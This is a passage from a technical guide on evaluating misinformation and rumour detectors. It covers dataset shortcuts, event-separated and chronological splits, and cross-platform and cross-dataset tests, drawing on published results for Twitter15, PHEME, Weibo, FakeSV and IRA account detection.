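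Users of the dataset should also check which column they train on. One column gives the truth value of the original PolitiFact item, and others record whether the tweet agreed with it. A tweet that correctly disputes a false item is marked "false" in the truth-value column, so a detector trained on that column would learn to flag corrections.

### Whether the claim can be checked at all

For the feasibility check, people read each claim without its author, date, images or surrounding thread and put it in one of three categories:

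- **Feasible:** the text contains enough information to verify the claim. One example is a statement that Bill Clinton was murdered by poison.
- **Feasible with web search:** something is missing, but a search could supply it. A claim that a law lets people go running during the state of alarm in Spain doesn't name the law, but the country and subject make it easy to find.
- **Not feasible:** the text is too vague even for a search. "Cases are going up because testing is going up" may be true in one place and month and false in another.

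Some claims cannot be verified from their text alone. If a detector that reads only the text labels these claims better than chance, it must be relying on shortcuts or on claims it has seen before.

Thibault and colleagues had eight annotators judge samples of 40 claims per dataset. Pairs of annotators who judged the same claim agreed 77% of the time. A majority vote is a poor way to settle the disagreements, because one person who thinks of a second plausible meaning has shown that the claim is ambiguous, even if everyone else missed it. The team therefore calculated a low estimate, counting ties as not feasible, and a high estimate, counting ties as feasible. Their main results use the average of the two.

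Most of the claims datasets contained a worrying share of claims that could not be assessed even with web search. Without search, the claims in the middle category become uncheckable too. Many datasets did badly even on the high estimate, and some contained almost nothing a reader could reliably verify on the low estimate. The figures for individual datasets are rough, since a sample of 40 claims has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points when half the claims are feasible to assess.

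The team also had GPT-4o mini, a language model, rate 300 items per dataset. It often rated longer texts as easier to check than single claims, probably because they supply more context. But the larger GPT-4o rated fewer claims as feasible to check, so a model's ratings are safer for comparing datasets than for estimating how many claims can be checked.

When GPT-4o labelled claims with the help of web search, feasibility ratings predicted which ones it got right barely better than chance (macro F1 of 51.4, averaged over datasets). A detector can guess correctly on a vague claim or fail on a clear but difficult one. The link was stronger across whole datasets, with a correlation of 0.56 between the share of feasible claims and the detector's score.

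Teams should also decide what evidence a detector's search may return. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) warns that evidence published after a claim can inflate a detector's score, because a claim that is easy to check today may have been impossible to check when it first spread.

### What a failed check proves

If a dataset fails a keyword or date check, a model can predict the labels without assessing the claims. A detector trained on the dataset will probably rely on the same feature, but the check does not prove that it will. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) tested detectors on 16 datasets and found that the detectors readily associate features such as sentiment and style with truth, whether or not the association is valid. Injecting artificial shortcuts usually lowered accuracy but occasionally raised it.

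An association that fails a check may still hold outside the dataset. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in language-understanding tasks every correlation between a simple feature and the label is spurious, because a competent reader has to consider the whole text. That standard is probably too strict for misinformation. The phrase "miracle cure" may well accompany false claims across a whole platform, and a detector that sorts posts for human review could reasonably use it. A politician's name is a much less reliable sign, because its link with falsehood depends on which rumours are circulating.

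A small random sample from the target population can often show whether an association in the dataset is misleading. If 99.6% of all posts naming Biden were false, 100 randomly chosen ones would contain about 0.4 true posts on average. Finding ten true ones would be strong evidence that the dataset is misleading. Confirming a weaker association takes many more posts.

Dates may act as a shortcut because of a change at the source of the labels. *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) reports that the share of real items in its PolitiFact data fell from an average of 51% in 2015–2019 to 38% in 2020–2024, so the date partly predicts the label in any dataset that spans both periods. The drop may reflect what PolitiFact chose to check, and it does not show that posts in general became less truthful.

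Passing these checks is even weaker evidence, since Thibault and colleagues warn that a dataset can do well on all their checks and still be unsuitable for a given use. FEVER's keyword score is below its baseline, but its claims are not real posts. DeFaktS has low keyword and date scores, but it covers only X, so it is still a poor sample for the German detector described earlier. The keyword check can also miss a house style that shows only in less common words.

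### What to do with a dataset that fails

Dropping the dataset makes sense if the shortcut affects much of the data and the team cannot collect replacements. Twitter16 is a good candidate because it has only 818 tweets, they are old, and their IDs nearly determine their labels. A team that needs to test generalisation may do better with a dataset whose builders checked for shortcuts before release, such as Verhoeven and colleagues' misinfo-general benchmark.

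Researchers can rebalance a dataset if it has enough true and false posts. For date shortcuts, Pelrine and colleagues suggest keeping the false tweets, which are harder to find, and replacing the true ones with others from the same dates. Collecting the replacements has become harder since X ended free access for researchers. This method also doesn't remove keyword shortcuts from the false tweets.

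Removing posts to balance the labels works only where both labels are reasonably common. In TruthSeeker2023, a team could keep 3,651 true and 3,651 false tweets naming Trump. Doing the same for Biden would leave 88 tweets out of 10,664. Harris has no true tweets to keep or weight more heavily, so the team would have to collect some or remove every tweet that names her. The team should rerun the forest after any of these changes, because other words may still predict the label.

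**The dataset can still be used for limited comparisons** if neither option is practical, but the keyword or date score should appear beside the detector's score. A detector that scores 70 on TruthSeeker2023 is 20 points above random guessing but only about three above a random forest that uses 40 words. If two detectors were both trained on the dataset, the one with the higher score may have made more use of the shortcuts. Comparisons are fairer between models that were not trained on it, such as the GPT-4 systems that Thibault and colleagues used as baselines, because a sound method may look poor beside one that has learned the dates.

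Whatever the team decides, it should read some of the data. Thibault and colleagues recommend inspecting the text, label and detector output for at least 25 random items that the detector labelled correctly and 25 that it got wrong. Before training the main detector, the team can use the keyword forest for this check. They found that reading a sample this size would have revealed the uncheckable claims in most of the datasets they examined.

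## Testing on unseen events and later dates

Keyword and date checks show whether a dataset contains a shortcut. To measure how much a detector depends on the shortcut, a team has to test the detector on posts where it no longer works. For datasets built around news stories, this means an event-separated split, in which no event appears in both the training and test sets, or a chronological split, in which the two sets come from different periods.

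Most of the evidence comes from three Twitter datasets about rumours: Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME. They are old, but researchers still use them; *TRGCN* (2026) evaluates a new detector on Twitter15 and Twitter16. A rumour in these datasets is a claim that was unverified when people began posting it, so it may turn out to be true. The four labels are true rumour, false rumour, unverified rumour and non-rumour. Some studies use all four and others only two or three, which changes the score that random guessing would get.

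### How event-based datasets are made

According to *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022), to build these benchmarks researchers usually pick an event that a fact-checking site such as Snopes has rated, extract keywords from the claim, search Twitter for them and keep the influential posts. They then copy the event's label onto every post. For Twitter15, the keywords came from the last part of the Snopes page's web address, and the collectors edited them by hand until the search gave precise results (*An Analytical Emotion Framework of Rumour Threads on Social Media*, 2025). Twitter15 has 1,490 labelled posts from only 298 events, and Twitter16 has 818 from 182.

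The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 posts about it are labeled "true", and 78 of them contain his name. Under Wu and Hooi's random split, about 54 of these posts would be in the training set and 18 in the test set. A detector that learns to associate the name with truth will get nearly all 18 right, but that association won't help it judge reports of other celebrities' deaths. Large events, meaning those with more than five posts sharing keywords, account for over 70% of the posts in both Twitter15 and Twitter16.

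Copying labels also introduces errors. Snopes rated a claim about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 false because someone had fabricated the image. The keywords "Malaysian Airlines" and "photo" also matched a tweet linking to a genuine Reuters photo, which entered Twitter15 with the label "false".

Twitter15 and Twitter16 contain another shortcut because their builders merged several earlier collections to balance the labels. In Twitter16, every tweet from one of these collections is true. Replies to and reposts of those tweets spanned about 185 hours on average, compared with at least 567 hours for tweets from the other collections. A detector that analyses how posts spread can therefore learn to recognise the collection. The rumours and non-rumours in these datasets also differ in subject matter. *Towards Real-World Rumor Detection* (2025) found that they come from markedly different news sections.

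PHEME avoids some of these problems. Its builders followed breaking news on Twitter instead of starting from fact-checks, and journalists labelled the conversations individually. But it covers only nine events, and the five largest account for 90% of its 6,425 conversations. For those five, *ISBC* (2026) reports a minimum of 100 retweets per tweet (25 for one event), so the data contain hardly any obscure rumours.

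### Random against event-separated splits

Wu and Hooi trained eight detectors on both kinds of split and averaged 20 runs of each. Four of the detectors analyse how replies and reposts spread (TD-RvNN, GLAN, BiGCN and SMAN), and four are language models that read the text (BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and DistilBERT). The researchers drew a sample of 973 PHEME tweets with roughly equal numbers of each label. All three datasets have four balanced labels, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

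| Dataset | Eight detectors, random split | Eight detectors, event-separated split | Random forest without text, event-separated split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% | 44.2% |
| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% | 55.6% |
| PHEME | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% | 26.9% |

The best accuracy on Twitter16 fell from 90.2% to 44.3%, or from about 65 percentage points above random guessing to about 19. The smaller drop on PHEME fits Wu and Hooi's diagnosis, because PHEME's labels apply to individual posts rather than whole events.

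The last column gives the results of a random forest that received only the number of interactions with each post and the length of time they covered. It outperformed all eight detectors on Twitter15 and Twitter16, but performed close to guessing on PHEME, which comes from a single source. Separating the events therefore does not remove the shortcut created by merging collections. On the two Twitter datasets, detectors that analyse how posts spread may have event-separated scores that are too high, even though those scores are already low.

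Two years earlier, Khoo, Chieu and colleagues (2020) came across the same effect while comparing datasets in *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions*. Their best detectors reached 85.2% accuracy on Twitter15 and 87.4% on Twitter16, both with random splits. On PHEME, where they followed earlier work in separating the events, the best macro F1 was only 39.5. The same detector scored 77.4 on a random split of PHEME, 37.9 points higher (the paper's text says 37.5), so the low score was largely due to separating the events. Guessing the three labels in proportion to their frequencies would score about 33, so on new events the detector was only about six points better than guessing.

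### Leaving out one event at a time

PHEME has too few events for a single event-separated split to be reliable, so researchers usually train on all the events but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat until every event has been the test set. In *All-in-one*, Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018) used this procedure to classify PHEME's rumours as true, false or unverified. The table gives the accuracy of their best model when they used the five largest events.

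| Event left out | Rumours | True | False | Unverified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney siege | 522 | 382 | 86 | 54 | 57.5% |
| Ottawa shooting | 470 | 329 | 72 | 69 | 64.5% |
| Charlie Hebdo shooting | 458 | 193 | 116 | 149 | 36.9% |
| Ferguson unrest | 284 | 10 | 8 | 266 | 33.8% |
| Germanwings crash | 238 | 94 | 111 | 33 | 42.0% |
| Prince concert in Toronto | 229 | 0 | 222 | 7 | – |
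| Putin's disappearance | 126 | 0 | 9 | 117 | – |
| Gurlitt art collection | 61 | 59 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Footballer Michael Essien and Ebola | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 | – |

The trained model's overall accuracy on the five events was 49.2%, slightly below the 51.1% from labelling every rumour true. Its macro F1 was higher (0.396 against 0.226) because it correctly classified some rumours of each kind.

The scores vary mainly because the mix of labels differs so much between events. In Ferguson, 94% of the rumours are unverified, whereas most of those in the Sydney and Ottawa data are true. A model trained on the other events will predict far too many true rumours in Ferguson. If the five events were a random sample of news events, their average accuracy of 47% would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. With the same variation between events, reducing the margin to five points would take about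 30 events, and thousands of extra tweets about Ferguson would hardly reduce it.

The four smaller events make the estimate even less stable, because each consists of little more than one story with one dominant label. If every event counts equally, the 14 rumours about Essien have as much weight as the 522 about the Sydney siege. Kochkina and colleagues instead pooled all the rumours, 60% of which come from the three largest events.

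The gap between models also depends on which events are tested. Kochkina and colleagues' best model, trained on several related tasks at once, beat a single-task model by 0.060 in macro F1 on five events and by 0.146 on nine. The lead grew mostly because the single-task model's score fell from 0.336 to 0.259. They also used Charlie Hebdo to choose the model's settings and then included it in the evaluation. A cleaner test would leave the tuning event out of the final score.

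In *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models*, Kochkina and Liakata (2020) set Charlie Hebdo aside in one experiment. A similar model reached 27.8% accuracy on the other PHEME events, below the one third expected from guessing at random among three labels. It scored 67.1% and 75.5% on random folds of Twitter15 and Twitter16.

Some events can also be harder than others for a model that was not trained on any of them. In *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026), a language model with a simple prompt recognised 42% of the rumours about Ferguson but 16% of those about Charlie Hebdo. A low score on one held-out event is therefore weak evidence that the training data caused the problem.

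### Splitting by date

Many datasets have dates but no event labels, so a chronological split is often easier to make than a split by event. In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) compared random and chronological splits on the three Twitter datasets and one from Weibo. They reduced each task to two labels, trained on the oldest 70% of posts, tuned on the next 10% and tested on the newest 20%. The table gives the results for BERT and the share of test posts that differed from some training post by only two or three words.

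| Dataset | Macro F1, random | Macro F1, chronological | Near-copies, random | Near-copies, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 87.9 | 52.9 | 23% | 2% |
| Twitter16 | 91.5 | 47.2 | 31% | 7% |
| PHEME | 84.8 | 73.7 | 16% | 3% |
| Weibo | 91.2 | 87.5 | 14% | 4% |

On Twitter15 and Twitter16, BERT did about as well on the newest posts as random guessing, which scores 50. These test sets are small (about 150 and 80 posts), so the exact figures are uncertain, but a drop of 35 points or more is far too large to be chance.

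Near-copies explain only a little of the difference in accuracy between random splits and splits that separate events. In the random split of Twitter15, BERT correctly labelled all 35 test posts that had a near-copy in the training set. Leaving those posts out lowers its accuracy only from 92% to 89%, because many of the remaining posts share names and other keywords with the training data. Events therefore need to be separated even when near-copies have been removed.

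In Twitter16 and the Weibo dataset, the two classes do not overlap in time, so a cut by date would leave only one class in the test set. Mu and colleagues instead sorted each class by date separately and took the newest 20% of each for testing. This gives a balanced test set, but it doesn't imitate deployment. If all the false posts are older than the true ones, the false test posts will predate the true training posts, and a detector can still use the period a post comes from to tell the classes apart.

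Splitting by date can also put tweets about the same event in both the training and test sets, as PHEME shows. Its five main events follow one another, and the 80% mark falls in the middle of the Charlie Hebdo tweets. Based on the sizes of the events, the test set should contain about 690 tweets on Charlie Hebdo and 469 on the Germanwings crash, and the training set about 810 earlier Charlie Hebdo tweets. About 60% of the test tweets would therefore concern an event that is also in the training set. When Mu and colleagues left out one event at a time, BERT's F1 was 70.7, three points lower than with the chronological split. That difference is smaller than the variation between events, so it does not show which test is harder.

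### Forward and backward in time

In a follow-up study, *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested whether replies, user profiles and images would help detectors cope with new rumours. They also reversed the chronological split, training on the newest posts and testing on the oldest. For each dataset, the table shows the accuracy of the detector that did best on the random split. Twitter15 and Twitter16 have four labels here, and the others have two.

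| Dataset | Detector's input | Random | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | Post and reply network | 83.8% | 41.5% | 49.8% |
| Twitter16 | Post and reply network | 85.4% | 48.9% | 51.7% |
| Weibo 16 (Chinese) | Post and comments | 95.5% | 94.6% | 79.2% |
| Weibo 20 (Chinese) | Post and comments | 95.9% | 85.0% | 94.0% |
| Sun-MM (English) | Post and image | 85.3% | 70.7% | 82.1% |

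The additional inputs did not solve the problem on Twitter. On Weibo, the losses depended heavily on whether the test posts were the newest or the oldest. Testing on the newest posts lowered scores by one point on Weibo 16 and eleven on Weibo 20, while testing on the oldest lowered them by sixteen and two. The gap in time is similar either way, so the passage of time alone cannot explain the difference. The result must also depend on which rumours fall in the oldest and newest fifths. Mu and colleagues suggest that results are generally better when testing on the oldest posts because some rumours recur. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing those rumours.

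Given only the comments, without the original post, the detector still scored 93.8% on the newest posts in Weibo 16 and 85.1% in Weibo 20. Comments on false rumours often contained words such as "false" and "truth", which suggests that the detector was partly detecting other users' debunking. That can help a moderator once a discussion has developed, but not in the first minutes after someone posts a rumour. The non-rumours in the Weibo datasets also came from mainstream media accounts, whose followers may write different kinds of comments regardless of whether a post is true.

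The researchers also measured word overlap, the number of distinct words found in both the training and test sets divided by the number found in either. In Twitter15 it was 19.6% with a random split and about 11% with either chronological split. Across datasets and splits, the correlation between overlap and BERT's accuracy was 0.865. This figure probably overstates the connection, because the two datasets with the least overlap also have four labels, which makes high accuracy harder to reach. Within Twitter15 and Twitter16, though, accuracy and overlap fell together.

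### Why some detectors lose little

Detectors trained on news articles can appear to perform much better on unseen events. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained detectors on articles about all other topics and tested them on articles about Covid-19, performance did not fall (the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, went from 0.43 to 0.46). Testing on articles from other years, however, lowered the MCC from 0.46 to 0.33. The researchers think performance did not fall on Covid-19 articles because established publishers covered the pandemic much as they had covered earlier news.

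How the labels were assigned probably matters at least as much. In Twitter15, all the posts about an event usually share one label, so a name associated with the event can predict the label. In Verhoeven and colleagues' data, each article takes its publisher's label, and both reliable and unreliable publishers wrote about Covid-19. The new vocabulary therefore gave little indication of the label, while the articles were long enough to reveal a familiar style. The result shows that a detector can still distinguish reliable from unreliable publishers when the news changes, but it is much weaker evidence that the detector can recognise a false claim about a new disease.

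*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) shows that a chronological split can fail to expose a publisher shortcut. Verma removed duplicates and the agency's name from ISOT, whose true articles all come from Reuters, and trained a simple word-frequency model on the rest. Average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 0.9995 on a random split and 0.9964 on a chronological one. The shortcut still worked on later articles because Reuters's style had hardly changed.

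With different topics in the test set, average precision fell to 0.9475 and F1 dropped from 0.99 to 0.81. Much of the drop in F1 occurred because the share of fake articles fell from 46% to 12%. When Verma restored the original share by resampling, F1 was 0.94. Chronological and event-separated splits often change this share, so a team should compare detectors on test sets with the same share of false items.

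### Recent tests on videos and Covid-19 rumours

In *T3SVFND*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) directly compared chronological and event-separated splits on newer material. They tested every detector in the table on both splits of FakeSV, a dataset of 3,654 short Chinese news videos covering 738 events. Half of the videos are fake.

| Detector | Trained on FakeSV | Chronological | Event-separated |
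|---|---|---|---|
| T3SVFND | Yes | 84.5% | 80.9% |
| SVFEND | Yes | 81.2% | 78.5% |
| FANVM | Yes | 79.7% | 74.2% |
| HCFC-Medina | Yes | 76.4% | 70.3% |
| HCFC-Hou | Yes | 74.9% | 68.9% |
| TikTec | Yes | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4 | No | 77.8% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 70.5% | 69.4% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o each scored about one point lower on the event-separated test than on the chronological one, which gives a rough idea of how much harder the event-separated videos were. Five of the six trained detectors lost between about three and six points, so familiar events probably helped them in the chronological test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long-running fake stories appeared both before and after the cutoff date. They did not report a random split, so their results cannot show how much either way of splitting the data reduces an inflated score.

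The drops are much smaller than on Twitter15. This may be because FakeSV averages about five videos per event, so no single event can dominate as the Paul Walker posts do. The detectors' use of sound, images and comments may also reduce the drops. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

*LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025) tested a larger change in time and subject. Detectors trained on pre-pandemic rumours generally did worse on Covid-19 tweets than those trained on Covid-19 tweets. This is a realistic test for a new crisis, although the two training sets also differ in how they were collected.

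### Choosing a split

The choice between an event-separated and a chronological split depends on what the detector will have seen before it is used. An event-separated split tests how a detector handles a story with no labelled examples. However, it may put later events in the training set, so it can't show whether a detector trained today will work next year. A chronological split tests that, but long-running stories can make the result look better. Keeping those stories in the test set is reasonable if the detector will also be used on them, provided the team reports their share of the set.

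A detector meant to catch new rumours is usually best tested on events that are both unseen and later than its training data. The team picks a cut-off date, trains only on posts and labels available by then, and tests on events that began afterwards. If a user posted a claim in May and a fact-checker labelled it in July, a detector with a June cut-off should not be trained on that label. Posts made after the cut-off about earlier events go into a separate test set. The difference between the detector's scores on the two test sets gives some idea of how much it benefits from familiar stories.

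*Lifelong Evolution* (2025) takes a step towards testing on later events by training on PHEME's five largest events one at a time, in date order. However, its labels are a problem because it counts rumours as fake news, even though journalists judged 329 of the 470 rumours about the Ottawa shooting to be true.

The Weibo experiments show how much a result can depend on the period tested, so it is safer to repeat the test with several cut-off dates than to rely on one. *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026) does this with false claims by Jair Bolsonaro, the former president of Brazil. One version trains on a six-month window that moves forward through the data. The other starts with six months of claims and keeps adding newer ones. Comparing them can show whether old examples still help the detector or make it worse.

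A team can also keep collecting new test data. *LiveFact* (2026) did so for November and December 2025, and the results of eight open models agreed closely between the two months. These months are too close together to show how slower changes affect detectors.

Separating events requires knowing which posts are about the same event. Mu, Song and colleagues wrote that none of their datasets grouped posts by event, but Wu and Hooi had already split Twitter15 and Twitter16 by event, using event numbers released with the data. If a dataset has no event numbers, a team can group posts by topic and wording, then read the largest groups to check whether the method has split any story in two. Even a few misplaced posts could put a rumour's name in both the training and test sets.

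Whichever split a team uses, it should report the score and mix of labels for each large event, and treat an average over only a few events as a rough estimate.

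## Testing on another platform or dataset

Event-separated and chronological splits change the news a detector has to classify, but the test posts still come from the same platform and the same collectors. In a cross-dataset test, developers train the detector on one dataset and test it on a separately collected one. If the datasets also come from different platforms, the test gives some idea of how well the detector would work on a platform where it has no labelled posts.

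### What changes between platforms

In *Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction*, Gerard, Blas and colleagues (2025) collected 5.73 million posts about the 2024 US election from X, TikTok, Truth Social and Telegram. All four platforms carried the story that FEMA, the US disaster agency, was blocking private rescuers after Hurricane Helene. The story appeared as a short line with two hashtags on X, a hesitant spoken question on TikTok, and a formal statement about a deliberate strategy on Telegram. A classifier given only a post's text identified its platform 67% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

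A detector can therefore use a platform's style as a shortcut. If most false posts in a training set come from Telegram and most true ones from X, it can score well by recognising Telegram posts. Gerard and colleagues removed nearly all traces of platform style by having a language model reduce each post to its bare claims, after which the classifier was right only 26% of the time. Annotators judged that 91.5% of 200 sampled claims kept the original meaning. The method suits detectors that compare claims with evidence, but it removes the tone and style that other detectors rely on.

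Platforms also differ in what users can do and what a detector can measure:

| | X | Reddit | Telegram channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | 280 characters for ordinary accounts | 40,000 characters | 4,096 characters |
| Replies | Public replies, unless the author restricts them | Nested comments | Only if the owner allows comments |
| Reposting | Reposts and quotes | Crossposts to other communities | Forwards that name the source |
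| Popularity | Likes, reposts, views | Upvotes minus downvotes | Views and reactions |
| Day-to-day moderation | The company | Mostly volunteers in each community | Mostly the channel's owner |

A detector that analyses replies has no input on a Telegram channel without comments. Moderation affects which posts are left to collect, since Reddit's volunteer moderators may delete a false post that a Telegram channel's owner would keep. Audiences also differ, and readers of a joke community may recognise a false statement as humour when readers elsewhere do not.

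### How to run a transfer test

1. List the features that both platforms have, define each one the same way on both, and drop the others.
2. Train the detector on the first platform, and choose its settings and threshold there. Labels from the second platform must not influence any of these choices.
3. Test the detector on the second platform.
4. Train the same kind of model on labelled data from the second platform, keeping the test items out of training, and score it on those same items.

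The transfer loss is how much worse the detector scores on the second platform than a model trained there. Comparing the detector's scores on the two platforms would be misleading, because posts on the second platform may be harder to classify even for a model trained there.

### Russian accounts on Twitter and Reddit

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, tested account classifiers trained on Twitter data on Reddit accounts. They studied the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts on several platforms. They trained models to distinguish the IRA accounts in Twitter's archive from ordinary Twitter accounts, using no Reddit labels. They then used the models to rank 96 IRA accounts on Reddit against up to 168 ordinary accounts with similar amounts of activity.

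Their main model ignores what accounts write. It uses a "production signature" made up of four groups of features:

- **Phase:** the hours of the day at which an account is active.
- **Schedule:** how far its activity is concentrated in certain hours and on weekdays.
- **Tempo:** the gaps between its actions.
- **Action mix:** its shares of original posts, replies and reposts.

The table gives the AUC for ranking IRA accounts above ordinary ones on Reddit.

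| Detector | Main input | Trained on Reddit | Trained on Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production signature | Timing and actions | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| BLOC | Actions and pauses | 0.978 | 0.918 |
| MPNet | Text | 0.980 | 0.812 |
| XLM-R | Text | – | 0.764 |
| Random forest | Text and links | – | 0.743 |

Timing and actions transferred much better than text. The production signature lost about 0.05 and MPNet lost 0.17. XLM-R scored 0.989 within Twitter, but the comparison has no Reddit-trained version of it. The production signature's figures are the better of two classifiers' results, which slightly inflates them. When the signature used only phase and schedule, its lead over MPNet was clear with one classifier (0.095) but uncertain with the other (0.046).

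Phase accounted for most of the transfer. Phase alone reached an AUC of 0.924, because IRA accounts kept Moscow office hours on both platforms. But phase does not identify the IRA specifically, since a phase model trained on Iranian accounts, whose working hours overlap with Moscow's, did almost as well on the Reddit IRA accounts (up to 0.88, compared with 0.91 for the model trained on IRA accounts in the same test).

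IRA accounts posted more than ordinary accounts on Twitter but less on Reddit. On Reddit, ranking accounts by posts per day had an AUC of 0.125, meaning it placed the ordinary account above the IRA account in about seven of every eight pairs. Tian and Rizoiu did not match the ordinary accounts for activity in this comparison, because matching removes most of the difference.

Tempo transferred poorly, with an AUC of 0.718. Its AUC was higher, up to 0.85, among the 64 IRA accounts with enough distinct timestamps. However, a measure of pace relative to each platform's norm ranked those 64 accounts no better than chance.

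Action mix transferred partly by luck. Its AUC of 0.951 was higher than the full signature's. But the IRA's Reddit accounts mostly submitted posts, while the ordinary accounts mostly commented, so any model that treated frequent original posts as suspicious would do well. A model trained on Chinese state-linked accounts had learned the opposite rule and scored 0.06.

A high AUC also does not guarantee a usable threshold. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary Reddit accounts, the full signature caught 68% of IRA accounts with one classifier and 43% with the other. Even if 1% of all accounts belonged to such an operation, 88% of the accounts flagged by the better classifier would be ordinary. Thresholds also did not transfer between platforms. One chosen on Reddit flagged 99% of ordinary Twitter accounts.

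The test covers only one operation on one pair of platforms. The researchers recovered 146 of the 944 suspected IRA accounts that Reddit had listed and could use 96, mostly the more active ones. All the accounts came from operations the platforms had already caught. The ordinary Twitter accounts were mostly Western and English-speaking, so the model may partly have learned to distinguish time zones and could wrongly flag a Russian who posts during working hours. The model also doesn't assess whether individual posts are true.

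A trial on unlabeled Telegram channels suggests that regular posting hours are a poor sign of deception. The timing model flagged 67% of 91 verified channels, but only 43.5% of 23 channels that shared sources with Iranian outlets.

### Early tests of content detectors

Tests of detectors that read posts or articles had already shown large losses, even without a change of platform. Ni, Li and Kao (2021), in *True or False*, trained the language model BERT on each of five datasets and tested every version on all five. Three contain tweets, and the researchers used only news headlines from the other two, GossipCop and PolitiFact. The table gives F1 scores, with results on the training dataset in bold.

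| Trained on | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | **89.6** | 60.6 | 38.5 | 50.3 | 43.4 |
| Twitter16 | 47.7 | **91.1** | 40.5 | 24.2 | 28.9 |
| PHEME | 45.7 | 25.8 | **84.3** | 50.9 | 56.3 |
| GossipCop | 43.4 | 47.1 | 44.3 | **81.6** | 57.9 |
| PolitiFact | 37.3 | 32.7 | 47.5 | 37.5 | **86.4** |

The average falls from 86.6 on the training dataset to 43.0 on the others. Ni and colleagues conclude that larger training sets generalise better, because the models trained on GossipCop and PHEME did best. The table supports this only weakly, since the models trained on GossipCop's 22,140 headlines and Twitter15's 742 tweets both average 48.2 on the other datasets, although the Twitter15 model benefits from Twitter16's similar topics.

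Some of the models had mainly learned to over-predict one label. The researchers wrote 200 simple statements, half of them true, such as "Human blood is generally red". The model trained on Twitter16 flagged 198 of them as false. A model that over-predicts one label can have a low F1 on a new dataset even if it still ranks posts fairly well, so it helps to report the AUC too.

The PHEME results have a more basic problem because Ni and colleagues labelled the posts by whether they were rumours, not by whether they were false, as Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models*. The 1,972 PHEME posts that Ni and colleagues counted as false match the number of rumours in the dataset's five largest events. Journalists judged 1,008 of those rumours true and 393 false, and the rest were unverified. A detector that correctly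 classified the true rumours as true would therefore have been marked wrong on them.

Kochkina and colleagues used consistent labels in their own comparison of PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16, which all contain tweets from about 2014 to 2016. Five models were 59–89% accurate on Twitter15 when trained on that dataset, and 30–40% accurate when trained on PHEME. Most of this drop probably comes from the change of events. In Wu and Hooi's experiment, described in the previous section, detectors trained on other events within Twitter15 were 31–43% accurate, so switching to a different dataset seems to have added little further loss. This comparison is approximate because the two studies used different models and splits.

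In the other direction, accuracy on PHEME fell from 47–63% to 15–25%. The mix of labels may explain much of this, since 63% of PHEME's conversations are non-rumours, compared with 26% of Twitter15's. The vocabulary gap alone cannot explain why results were worse in this direction. Kochkina and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as the difference in word frequencies grew (a correlation of −0.76 across dataset pairs), but by their measure the difference was smaller when training on Twitter15 and testing on PHEME than the other way round.

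They also tested the models on COVID-RV, a new set of 775 Twitter conversations about Covid-19 from 2020. No model had a higher macro F1 than the 0.285 that comes from labelling everything true. Three things had changed besides the date:

- The subject was new.
- The models could answer "unverified" and, in most cases, "non-rumour", although neither label occurs in COVID-RV.
- All 62 claims behind the conversations are false, so "true" means that the first tweet rejects a false claim. In the older datasets, it means that a rumour turned out to be correct.

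Adding one labelled conversation per claim to the training data raised BERT's accuracy from 3% to 58%. The gain came mostly from labelling nearly every conversation false, which suggests that much of the original failure occurred because the training data didn't show which labels were common in the test data.

### Similar news, different datasets

In *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* (2022), Hoy and Koulouri kept the topic and period roughly constant by choosing four datasets of political news articles with a strong focus on the 2016 US election. They trained 30 combinations of text features and models on each dataset. The table gives average accuracies.

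| Trained on | Same dataset | Other three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 95% | 52% |
| Kaggle Fake or Real | 86% | 52% |
| Kaggle Fake News Competition | 90% | 36% |
| FakeNewsNet | 54% | 54% |

The drop for ISOT is consistent with the Reuters shortcut described earlier. "Reuters" was the word that most often led a model towards predicting "real", and articles from other reliable publishers lack that cue. The FakeNewsNet results provide little evidence about transfer because the models trained on it performed close to chance even on their own dataset.

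The 36% for the Kaggle competition data is well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because of a labelling mistake. Hoy and Koulouri took 1 to mean true and 0 to mean fake, but the competition used 1 for unreliable articles. Their analysis of influential words supports this explanation, since it listed "Mr", "Ms" and "York", all typical of the *New York Times*, as signs of fake news. With the labels reversed, 36% would become 64%, still a large drop from 90%. The other models' scores on this dataset would probably also rise. When a two-class detector does much worse than chance on a new dataset, the team should check the label coding before looking for other causes.

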